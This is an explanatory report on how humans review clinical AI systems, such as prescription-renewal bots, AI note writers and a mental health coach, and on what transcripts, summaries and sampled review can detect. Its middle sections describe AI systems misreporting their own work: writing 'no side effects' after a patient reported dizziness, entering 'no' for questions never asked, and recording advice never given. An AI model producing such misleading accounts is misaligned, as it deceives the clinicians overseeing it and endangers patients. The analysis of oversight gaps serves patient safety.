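# Human review of clinical AI: what reading transcripts and summaries can and cannot catch

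## What clinical AI leaves on record and who reviews it

Clinical AI is software that does part of a clinician's work, such as asking about symptoms, writing up a visit or renewing a prescription. Most recent systems run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. These systems make mistakes, some of which could hurt a patient. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a doctor, nurse or therapist reads a record of what the system did, either before its output takes effect or afterwards. How well this protects patients depends on what the record contains, when someone reads it, and how many of its errors the reader notices.

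Most of these records are transcripts or summaries. A transcript is the full text of what the patient and the AI said to each other. A summary is a shorter account of the encounter, such as the clinical note in a patient's chart, and the AI usually writes it. A reader with both can check one against the other, but a reader with only the summary cannot see what the AI left out.

### The systems and their records

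An AI that interviews patients takes the medical history, asking the questions a doctor would ask before settling on a diagnosis. Google has tested one such research system, AMIE, on actors playing patients. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) describes a version that may question the patient but may not give individual medical advice. Each interview leaves a transcript, a clinical note and a draft message to the patient, and a primary care physician can edit the note and the message before anything is sent. The note has four parts: what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan. The physician can check the patient's account against the transcript line by line, but the diagnoses and the plan are inferences, so checking them takes medical judgement.

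Reply drafters are models that propose answers to the messages patients send their clinics through online portals. A doctor or nurse edits the draft and sends it. The record contains only the patient's message, the draft, and the reply that was sent. There is often no back-and-forth, so if the patient's message lacks an important detail, the draft may answer without it.

AI note writers turn the conversation during a visit into a clinical note. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, lists this "ambient listening" among the benefits already available to clinicians. The note always survives, but the audio or transcript behind it survives only if the clinic or the vendor keeps it. The clinician who signs the note was in the room and can compare it with memory, which reviewers of the other systems here cannot do.

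*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI mental health coach that the US company Grow Therapy runs for clients to use between therapy sessions. The client's own therapist can open the transcripts and switch the tool off. Psychologists and social workers read a selection of the conversations for quality. An automated evaluator, a separate AI model, also scores each conversation against a rubric written by clinicians. A flagged conversation is one that an automated check has marked for human attention. The client has already read any bad advice by the time a person reviews the conversation, whereas a decision that follows an interview can still be held back.

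AI systems that renew prescriptions leave the most varied record. In Utah, the company Doctronic is piloting an AI that renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps. The patient passes an identity check and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system queries Surescripts, a US network that holds prescription records, to see whether a doctor has since changed the dose. The AI then asks the patient about the reason for the drug, how well it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any lab tests that were due. It approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician, and the system logs each decision point.

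The photograph and the Surescripts query help a reviewer because they come from outside the conversation. Most of the remaining record is the patient's own account. For example, a reviewer may read that a patient has had the recommended blood test without seeing the result.

Physicians working for the company read individual renewal cases. Pharmacists see that a prescription came from an AI and can send it back to a physician. The state receives a monthly report with agreement rates and redacted excerpts from a random sample. The company also runs a free health chat, anonymous by default, which had handled more than 14 million conversations by the time of the company's proposal. The agreement's staged physician review covers the renewals but not the chat.

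### When the reading happens

An invented case shows how much the timing matters. A 34-year-old woman who is eight weeks pregnant asks an AI service for a 90-day refill of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug that can injure a developing fetus. The AI does not ask about pregnancy, and she does not think to mention it. The missing question is an omission, which means something clinically relevant that the AI did not ask, did not say or left out of the summary.

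Under live supervision, a clinician watches the conversation as it happens and can interrupt it. If the AI fails to ask something important, the clinician can ask the patient while she is still at the keyboard, when her answer can still affect the decision. This requires a clinician's attention for the full length of every conversation.

Sign-off before release means a clinician reads the record and approves the AI's output before it takes effect. Suppose an AI handles a prescription renewal for a pregnant patient without asking whether she is pregnant. The physician reviews the record after the conversation has ended but before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. If the physician notices the missing question, they can refuse the renewal or call her. Otherwise they approve the drug, and the remaining check is a pharmacist who may not know about the pregnancy either.

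Retrospective review means reading the record after the AI's advice or decision has reached the patient. If a reviewer reads her record the next day, a phone call can still stop her from taking most of the new supply, but by a month later she would have had a month of exposure. Where physicians read only a sample of records, they may never read hers. They might still find the same omission in another patient's renewal, and the company could then add the question for later patients.

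Fixed rules in the software can partly help. *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, from the Utah Department of Commerce, describes a second renewal service, Legion, whose AI must transfer the patient to a human clinician if it detects pregnancy, suicidality or severe adverse effects. That rule would protect the woman in the example only if the AI detected her pregnancy.

Live supervision and sign-off suit some systems better than others. A renewal has one output, so a physician can hold it for an hour without changing the nature of the service. In a coaching conversation, every AI reply is a new output, so sign-off would mean approving each message before the client saw it, and a client who writes late at night might wait until morning for an answer.

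A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each AI output, and "on the loop" when a person oversees the whole system and examines selected cases. Utah's plan for Doctronic starts with a human in the loop and ends with a human on the loop. In the middle stage, physicians read every renewal soon after the AI issues it, which is thorough but too late to withhold approval. A patient also can't tell from the phrase "in the loop" how carefully the person reads. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that doctors were still in the loop but that the AI was doing all the work.

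### What the reading is for

People who propose review often have different purposes in mind. The most obvious is to prevent harm to an individual patient, which requires someone to read that patient's record early enough to act on it.

Reviewers can also estimate how often the system errs. Speed hardly matters for this purpose, but the reviewer needs a random sample, because the most worrying conversations will contain errors at a higher rate than the system's average. The reviewer also needs a way to determine the right answer independently of the AI's conclusion.

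Reviewers looking for faults to correct need nearly the opposite selection. It makes sense for them to read the worst-looking cases, since a few examples can be enough to reveal a pattern. For instance, reviewers of the Grow Therapy coach noticed that its safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they did not need, and the company adjusted the thresholds. The discovery was useful even without an estimate of how common the problem was.

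Review also assigns responsibility. A physician who signs off on an AI's plan answers for it, and Stutz and Harris present their design partly as a way to keep the overseeing physician accountable. Responsibility is less clear in Utah, where the Doctronic agreement makes the company responsible for monitoring its system and leaves an injured patient free to seek any legal remedy. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, nevertheless told Utah's licensing board that questions of accountability and liability remained open. A signature shows who approved a decision but does not make the review more careful, and a physician who signs a hundred renewals in a hurry is still responsible for all of them.

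These purposes can interfere with each other. In April 2026 Utah's regulators explained to the state's medical board why they would not suspend the Doctronic pilot. Their *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) said that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so patients were already receiving the standard of care. The regulators also planned to judge the system's performance by the same physicians' agreement with the AI. The same reviews therefore had to protect patients and measure the AI, and a careless reviewer would undermine both.

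Reviewer sensitivity is the share of errors a reviewer notices in the records they read. Concordance is how often the reviewer and the AI reach the same decision. Suppose the AI approves 100 renewals and 10 of them are mistakes. A physician who catches all 10 and objects to nothing else has 100 percent sensitivity and 90 percent concordance. If the physician catches only 4, sensitivity falls to 40 percent but concordance rises to 96 percent, because each missed mistake counts as agreement.

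Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, lowers sensitivity and raises concordance at the same time. In its letter, the American College of Physicians warned that clinicians may trust an algorithm's recommendations too much, and it held that concordance rates alone do not establish that a tool is safe to use independently.

Utah's slides offer a somewhat better comparison, reporting that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. Careful doctors differ over some renewals, so 100 percent agreement isn't a sensible target. But two doctors can agree and both miss the same thing, especially if the AI never asked about it.

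### The disagreement over staged and selective review

Utah's regulators believe an AI that renews prescriptions can safely be given more autonomy in stages. At first, physicians approve every renewal, and each disagreement with the AI is scored for risk. If the results are consistently safe, physicians instead review renewals soon after they are issued, and later review random samples. The state can change or cancel the pilot at any point. The state's slides list a "digital residency", modeled on a junior doctor's supervised years, as one possible route to licensing an AI. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, called the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards.

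Doctronic, the AI's developer, also notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical contact with the patient, or by asking a standard set of questions. If that is how most renewals happen, an AI that asks every patient about side effects and other medicines may be more thorough than ordinary care, even if nobody checks it. Doctronic also cites Utah's shortage of primary care doctors and the harm to patients who run out of medication. In October 2026, Utah also approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

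Physician bodies want a physician to review the decision when it is made. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. It argued that no refill is merely routine, because each one requires a clinician to reassess the dose, the side effects, possible new interactions and whether the drug still works. The board wrote that patients who refill without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request is sometimes when a doctor discovers that a condition is getting worse.

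The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, has taken a similar position. Its August 2026 framework, reported by Owens (2026) in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, keeps physicians central to care and humans in the loop. Doctors have a professional interest in that conclusion, and developers have a commercial interest in the opposite one.

The two camps disagree less than the request for suspension suggests. The College opposes autonomous renewals "unless and until" independently validated evidence shows them to be safe. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Association's October framework for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks as well as giving advice) also makes clinical authority conditional on evidence. Much of the dispute is therefore over what counts as evidence. Utah's agreement makes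 concordance one of its main benchmarks, while the College wants to know whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, contributes to medication errors or does worse for some groups of patients.

Scult and colleagues disagree that reading everything is the safe option. They cite vigilance research that found even motivated people struggle to stay alert for rare events beyond about half an hour. As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, and the reviewer's job shifts from clinical judgement to waiting for something to go wrong. A clinician reading hundreds of mostly harmless conversations may then miss the one that matters. They propose instead that automated checks cover every conversation, while clinicians review the cases most likely to need them and a random sample of the rest.

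Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy and a fourth advises it, and selective review costs the company far less than full review would. Scult and colleagues also stretch the vigilance findings somewhat, since a physician deciding on a renewal has to make a judgement in every case and is not just watching a screen for a signal. Selective review can also fail if the automated checks miss conversations that need review. If Scult and colleagues are right about human attention, however, the problem extends well beyond coaching. The physicians who approve every renewal in the first stage of Utah's pilot would also be missing errors, and the state would be counting those misses as agreement.

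## What transcripts and summaries show and leave out

A reviewer can only notice an error that is visible in the records they have. In another invented case, a 62-year-old man asks an AI service to renew his lisinopril. The AI asks how he is getting on with the drug, and he types that he sometimes feels dizzy when he stands up. The AI moves on to his other prescriptions. It never asks about over-the-counter painkillers, and he doesn't mention that he takes ibuprofen for his knee most days. He says he had a blood test in the spring and assumes it was fine because nobody called him, but his potassium was high. The AI approves the renewal and writes in its summary, "No side effects. Blood test done."

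Lisinopril and ibuprofen can each raise potassium, and taking them together puts extra strain on the kidneys. Very high potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. The dizziness could also mean his blood pressure is now too low. A doctor who knew all this would probably want a new blood test before renewing anything.

How much of this a reviewer could detect depends on what material they have. Each row in the table below adds to the rows above it.

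| What the reviewer has | What they could detect |
|---|---|
| The summary | Nothing clearly wrong |
| The transcript | He reported dizziness, so "no side effects" is false |
| Clinical knowledge, applied to the transcript | The AI should have followed up the dizziness and asked about over-the-counter painkillers |
| Laboratory results and medication lists | His last potassium result was high |
| Follow-up with the patient | He takes ibuprofen most days, and the renewal may or may not have harmed him |

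### Errors visible in the summary alone

Some errors are odd enough for a reader to catch from the note alone. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI note writers. One note gave a patient's temperature as 13.7°C. Another called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Two of the products also included physical examination findings in notes of telephone consultations. A reader could catch this error if the note made clear that the consultation was by phone.

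Nothing in the man's summary stands out like this. The sentence about side effects looks normal because most patients who renew a blood pressure drug have none to report. A physician reading the summary might notice that it doesn't mention painkillers, but couldn't tell whether the AI had failed to ask or had left out his answer. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* draws the same distinction for AI systems that interview patients before a visit, and notes that the two failures need different corrections. A developer would have to fix the interview in the first case and the summary in the second.

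### Errors that appear on checking the transcript

A reviewer who has the transcript can check each statement in the summary against it. Researchers have done this on a large scale for AI-written notes, mostly notes on conversations between patients and human clinicians.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used GPT-4 to write notes from the transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations. They did this under 18 set-ups, producing 450 notes. Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two reviewers for each. A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if it was missing from the note. Either error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

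The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47 percent) and found that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45 percent). They rated 44 percent of the hallucinations and 17 percent of the omissions as major. But omissions were so much more common that the average note had about 0.6 major omissions and 0.2 major hallucinations.

About 30 percent of the hallucinations were negations, which contradicted something said in the consultation. An example would be writing "no side effects" after the patient complained of dizziness. Asgari and colleagues considered negations the most worrying hallucinations because a later reader without the full conversation may not be able to tell which version is true.

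These rates are hard to apply to current products. The model dates from 2023, and the totals mix good set-ups with bad ones because the researchers were developing prompts for their own product. In one series of experiments, better instructions cut major omissions from 61 to zero across 25 notes.

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five finished AI note-writing products and graded the notes against lists of the key facts in each visit. On average, the notes omitted or misrecorded 26 percent of those facts. The four commercial products had error rates between 17 and 23 percent, and a free one had 46 percent. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions. The 26 percent average is much higher than Asgari and colleagues' 3.45 percent partly because Asgari's team measured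 omissions against every sentence in the transcript, including many that no note needs, while Anderson and Mohan's team counted only key facts.

The average note in Anderson and colleagues' study had three errors that could cause moderate to severe harm. Two products left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. In a case of pneumonia with sepsis, the doctor planned to admit the patient and start antibiotics immediately, but the free product's note listed admission only as something to consider. The researchers rated this error as potentially fatal.

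Evidence from real patients is less alarming but also less rigorous. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis in which 31 physicians rated 356 AI drafts of their own visit notes. They found omissions in 18 percent of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5 percent. About 5 percent contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. The physicians compared the drafts with their memory of the visit, typically about four hours later, rather than with a recording, so they could not have reported the omission of details they had also forgotten.

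The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers 20 AI note writers that the province had approved for purchase. Each vendor submitted notes on the same two simulated recordings, and all 20 note writers made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented content, such as "no masses found" when nobody had mentioned masses. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one recording. The vendors produced these notes without supervision and could have submitted the best of several attempts, so their products may do worse in ordinary use.

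In the census by Fox and colleagues, 177 of 565 notes (31 percent) contained at least one verified failure. AI models searched for possible errors, and a panel of other AI runs then tried to refute each one. A physician author upheld 20 of 21 findings in one sample, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another. Mistakes about allergies and medicines were the largest group. On the study's severity scale, 476 of 617 graded findings could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. The note writers had no access to patient records, which would normally supply the patient's name and the date. If invented identities and dates are not counted as failures, the share of notes with failures falls to 25 percent.

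The same study shows why published error rates vary so much. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instructions to the AI reviewer with lenient ones, the share of suspected errors it accepted rose from 9 to 79 percent. Depending on the standard, 28 to 97 percent of the notes in a test sample had a verified failure. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. To compare two products, a hospital therefore needs results from the same test, with the same definition of an error.

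Clinicians' own notes also contain errors and omissions. However, UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians' notes scored higher for quality than AI notes for all five recorded visits.

A transcript of speech, unlike a typed chat, can also contain transcription errors. Anderson and colleagues found an average of 14 errors in each transcript from the four commercial products, and about a fifth of these carried over into the note. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* reports that speech recognition gets roughly 25 percent of words wrong in mental health settings. If the software mistranscribes a drug name, the transcript and the note may contain the same error, so the reviewer would need the audio to catch it.

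### Why omissions are harder to find

If a patient mentions dizziness and the AI writes "no side effects" in its summary, a reviewer checking that claim knows to look for side effects in the transcript and can find the dizziness. If the AI leaves side effects out of the summary, the reviewer has to read the transcript, decide that the dizziness matters, and then notice that it is missing from the summary.

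A summary with gaps can still read well. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products left out words or details, yet the evaluators rated every product's notes as good or excellent.

An experiment on AI reviewers shows the same difficulty. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy with one error. Eight versions of an AI judge scored both notes against the transcript. They ranked the flawed copy lower 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when it was a removed fact. Guessing would have given 50 percent.

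The judges did somewhat better after the researchers changed the task. One version, which first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each of them in the note, still flagged only 25 percent of the notes with omissions, along with 3 percent of the correct ones. People may not have this particular trouble with omissions, since an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite found that physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they missed most of both.

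### Questions the AI never asked

A summary can match the transcript perfectly even if the AI conducted a poor interview. Nobody mentions ibuprofen in the man's conversation, so a summary without it is faithful to the transcript. To spot the omission, a reviewer must know that painkillers matter for someone on lisinopril and think of them without a prompt from the text.

The AI's summary of the dizziness was false, an error any attentive reader could find. The AI also failed to ask how often he felt dizzy, whether he had fallen, or what his blood pressure was at home. A reviewer needs some clinical knowledge to notice that omission.

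Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, compared GPT-4o with clinicians in a small pilot at Johns Hopkins University. Six clinicians interviewed simulated psychiatric patients by text, and GPT-4o interviewed the same patients in ten sessions. Each patient had a safety concern, such as a risk of self-harm. GPT-4o identified the concern in nine of its ten interviews, compared with three of six for the clinicians. But in six of its interviews, GPT-4o changed the subject without acknowledging what the patient had disclosed. For example, after one patient said they got tired of everything sometimes, it next asked about concentration.

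The model also filled in a form from each transcript, and some of its answers concerned topics that nobody had raised in the interview. Shi and colleagues reported such answers at a rate of 57 percent for the AI's interviews (21 of 37) and 28 percent for the clinicians' (5 of 18). All were negatives, and nearly all were correct.

Most patients don't have any given risk factor, so an AI that writes "no" without asking will usually be right. This makes the habit hard to catch, because a reviewer who checks a few of these answers against the patients' histories may find nothing wrong. The answer will be wrong for the patients who do have the risk factor, and they are the ones for whom the question mattered.

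The pilot used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and 16 interviews with simulated patients can't establish how often current systems do this. It still shows that reviewers should look for a disclosure followed by an unrelated question, or a "no" in the summary without a matching question in the transcript.

### Facts outside the conversation

The man answered honestly about his blood test, but he was wrong. A reviewer could not learn his potassium result from the transcript, however carefully they read it. They would need the laboratory record, or at least a rule against approving the renewal until someone has seen the result.

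Each outside source covers only some of what a patient takes. A prescription history like the one Doctronic's system checks wouldn't include ibuprofen bought at a supermarket, and a photograph shows only the pill bottle the patient chooses to photograph.

Video can capture details that audio misses. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* compared video with audio alone for 100 simulated medication histories. The AI correctly recorded 98 percent of 2,160 details with video and 81 percent with audio alone. The gap was widest for the strength and form of each medicine (97 percent versus 28 percent), presumably because people seldom read that part of the label aloud.

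Transcripts leave out some of what a clinician learns by being with the patient. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) separates the parts of a therapist's note that the transcript supports from those that draw on watching and handling the patient, measurements, the chart or clinical judgement. *Beyond human ears* points out that audio cannot capture body language or visible signs of distress. A typed chat also loses tone of voice. The man might look pale or sound short of breath, and nobody reading his record would know.

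Patients also hold things back. Shi and colleagues designed their simulated patients to play down substance use at first and to mention self-harm only if the interviewer asked directly and carefully. The man might also say he takes his lisinopril every day when he often skips it. Gaps between his refills could raise suspicion, but the transcript would contain only his answer.

A reviewer who reads a chat on the day it takes place can judge whether the AI's list of possible diagnoses is reasonable, but may have to wait to learn whether it is correct. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE with 100 real patients before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE gave each patient a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers checked the patients' charts eight weeks after the visit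 and found that AMIE's list had included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases.

For the man with high potassium, follow-up could mean a blood test a week later and a phone call about the dizziness. This would also show whether the AI's mistakes had harmed him. Even if he was well, the renewal was careless, so reviewers who count only bad outcomes would miss many errors of this kind.

### Why the AI's own summary is weak evidence

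When an AI interviews a patient and then summarises the interview, the reviewer relies on the AI's account of its own work. If the AI didn't recognise dizziness as a possible side effect, it would not ask about it or include it in the summary, and a reviewer with only the summary would miss both failures.

Errors in a summary can also make an encounter look more thorough than it was. For example, a summary may record an examination that never happened, or a "no" to a question that nobody asked. In one note from the census by Fox and colleagues, a clinician had asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the AI recorded that the patient received this advice during the visit. A company could review many summaries with errors like these and conclude that its AI was asking all the right questions.

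This problem may be worse with AI interviewers than in the studies of note writers, because after an AI interview only the patient can correct the summary from memory, and the patient may never see it.

Reviewers use summaries because transcripts take much longer to read. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the average transcript had 110 sentences and the average note had 29. A summary also puts the drug, the dose and the side effects where a physician expects them. Reading the full transcript doesn't guarantee a better review, because a tired physician could easily miss one remark about dizziness among 110 sentences.

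One compromise is to link each statement in the summary to the passage that supports it. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) describes a platform that now shows clinicians the source data behind each AI summary. A physician could click on "no side effects" and either land on the man's remark about dizziness or find that the statement had no source. Either would be a good reason to stop the renewal. But if the AI chooses the links, it could link to his answer to some other question, and a hurried physician might not notice. Links also wouldn't reveal an omission, because every link could be correct in a summary that didn't mention side effects at all.

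Software could work in the opposite direction and highlight anything in the transcript that the summary omits. This is roughly what the improved AI judge did when it listed the facts first. Such software might catch the dizziness, but not the painkillers, which appear in neither document.

A fixed form could show which questions the AI didn't ask. For each important topic, the AI would have to enter "reported", "denied" or "not asked". A physician who saw "not asked" next to over-the-counter painkillers could send the question to the patient without opening the transcript. Asgari and colleagues tried something similar when they told GPT-4 to write "unknown" where the transcript lacked information. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across 25 notes, although they also changed other instructions. Someone would still need to check the form against the transcript, since an AI that writes "no"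 for unasked questions could also enter "denied".

The patient can check the summary too. In the Boston study, AMIE summarised its understanding and invited corrections before offering any diagnoses. Given that chance, the man could have objected to "no side effects", but he would have had no reason to mention ibuprofen. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* cautions that a patient's approval doesn't prove that every detail is right.

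A company can also have clinicians read the full transcripts for a random sample of patients and only the summaries for the rest. Comparing the two would show how often the summaries mislead. Clinicians would need to read more transcripts if the errors are rare.

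## How sampling and workload limit what review can detect

Suppose physicians read 250 renewals approved by an AI and find nothing seriously wrong. The AI may be very safe, or it may make a serious error in one of every 200 renewals. At that error rate, more than a quarter of samples this size would contain no serious errors. How reassuring a clean record is depends on how many cases the physicians read and what share of errors they would have noticed.

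### What a clean sample shows

Let p be the share of renewals that contain a serious error. The chance that one renewal is free of error is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent renewals are all free of error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

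p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. The paper applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series included a blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

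The Utah Department of Commerce's agreement with Doctronic requires physicians to review renewals before release for the first 250 patients and after release for the next 1,000. If they found no serious errors in the first 250, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 3/250, or 1.2 percent. After 1,250 cases without a serious error, it would be 0.24 percent.

These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate is probably lower. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, argue that hospitals also need a best estimate, and they propose 2/(5n), which gives 0.16 percent for 250 clean cases. Their formula is useful for comparing two procedures when neither has caused harm yet. The upper bound is more relevant to a regulator deciding whether physicians can stop checking every case, because the regulator needs to know how high the AI's failure rate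 could be even though no one has seen a failure.

If the physicians do find one serious error in 250 cases, the upper bound rises to about 1.9 percent. But that one error doesn't prove that the AI's error rate is above the regulator's limit. Even an AI that errs once in 10,000 renewals would produce at least one error in 2.5 percent of such samples. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach*, a guide to animal disease surveillance, similarly explains that all-negative tests for infection support the conclusion that prevalence is below a threshold, but one positive test doesn't show that prevalence is above it.

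### Allowing for errors the reviewer misses

The rule of three assumes that the physicians notice every serious error in the cases they read. If they notice only a share s, then the chance that a given case contains an error and that the physician notices it is p × s. Replacing p with ps in the derivation gives

p ≈ 3/(ns)

An experiment on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages suggests that s, the share of errors reviewers catch, may be near 0.3. At that sensitivity, finding no errors in 250 cases provides only about as much evidence of safety as finding none in 75 cases with perfect review.

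| Cases read, no serious error noticed | Upper bound if s = 1 | Upper bound if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 4% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.8% |

Vets have dealt with the same problem for decades, because a country that wants to export cattle must show that its herds are free of a disease by using imperfect tests on a sample of animals. In their review of the statistical methods for this, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain that early methods assumed a perfect test and later ones corrected for missed infections. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* calculated that a survey of African swine fever on Atauro Island in Timor-Leste would need 29 clean samples to rule out a prevalence of 10 percent, using a test that detects 98 percent of infections. With a test that detected only 30 percent, the survey would have needed about 100.

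The formula also relies on several assumptions about the cases:

- The physicians read a random selection of the cases that they want to draw conclusions about.
- Every case has the same chance of containing an error, and an error in one case doesn't make an error in another more likely.
- The physicians have the same chance of noticing each error.
- They agree on what counts as a serious error.

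The last assumption is weaker than it sounds. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), clinicians judged whether individual decisions by clinical AI systems contained an error. Their agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.16 on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm. A sample that one physician finds free of errors might therefore contain several by another physician's standard.

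Some errors also leave no trace in the record, like the ibuprofen that nobody mentioned. For those errors s is zero, and reading more cases doesn't lower the bound.

### How long a rare error can go unnoticed

A service that handled 10,000 prescription renewals a month and made a serious error in one of every 2,000 would make five serious errors a month. If physicians read a random 5 percent of the renewals, the low end of the 5 to 10 percent in Doctronic's final stage, their 500 cases would contain 0.25 serious errors on average, or one every four months. If they noticed 30 percent of the serious errors in the cases they read (s = 0.3), they would notice 0.075 a month, or about one every 13 months.

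For a 95 percent chance of noticing at least one error, the expected number of noticed errors has to reach about three, for the same reason that 3 appears in the rule of three. At 0.075 noticed errors per month, that takes 40 months, during which the AI makes about 200 serious errors.

| Share of cases read | s | Errors noticed per month | Months until a 95% chance of noticing one | Serious errors by then |
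|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.075 | 40 | 200 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.25 | 12 | 60 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.15 | 20 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 30 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2 | 10 |

The physicians could notice an error sooner than this. They have an even chance of doing so within about nine months, but the AI would have made about 46 serious errors by then. Patients and pharmacists might also report a problem sooner.

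Sampling does little to protect any individual patient. If a patient receives a dangerous renewal, the chance that a physician reads the case is 5 percent, and the chance that a physician both reads it and notices the error is 1.5 percent. Reading every case would raise the chance of detection to 30 percent.

A period of full review at the start might not expose the problem either. This service would process its first 1,250 renewals in under four days. If physicians read all of them and had a 30 percent chance of noticing each serious error, there would be an 83 percent chance that they noticed none.

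One serious error in 2,000 cases may be better than a busy clinic manages, but the company would struggle to show that its AI was that good. To bring the upper bound on the error rate down to one in 2,000, physicians would have to read 6,000 cases without finding a serious error if they noticed every one, or 20,000 if they noticed only 30% of them (s = 0.3).

Researchers who study rare behavior in language models have the same difficulty. *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that sampling enough transcripts becomes impractical as the behavior gets rarer, and that a model can do things after release that were too rare to appear in testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples from a second model that is more likely to produce harmful answers, then reweights the results to estimate how often the original model would produce them. A developer could use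 this method to estimate how often its AI gives a dangerous answer to a particular question, but would still need real conversations to learn how often patients ask it.

### Choosing which cases to read

In a random sample, every case has the same chance of selection. Random sampling is the simplest way to estimate how often the AI errs overall, and it doesn't require physicians to know in advance where the errors are. But it gives them few examples of anything rare. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 monthly renewals are for blood thinners. A random sample of 500 renewals would include about 20 of them. Even if physicians found no errors in those 20, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 14 percent.

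In a stratified sample, the company divides the cases into groups and decides how many to read from each. Physicians could read 100 blood thinner renewals and 400 of the other 9,600. The workload would be the same, but if all 100 blood thinner cases were clean, the bound for that group would fall to 3 percent. To estimate the overall error rate, the company would then have to weight the results, because each blood thinner case it read represents four renewals and each of the others represents 24. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* uses this method to sample AI decisions for physician review, giving each of the n cases drawn from a group of N a weight of N/n.

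In a risk-triggered sample, physicians read the cases that look most likely to contain an error, perhaps because an automated check flagged them or the conversation was unusually long. Physicians find more errors per hour of reading this way. Scult and colleagues report that clinicians confirmed lower quality about four times as often in flagged coaching conversations as in unflagged ones. But physicians can't tell from such a sample how often the AI errs overall, or how many errors the automated check missed.

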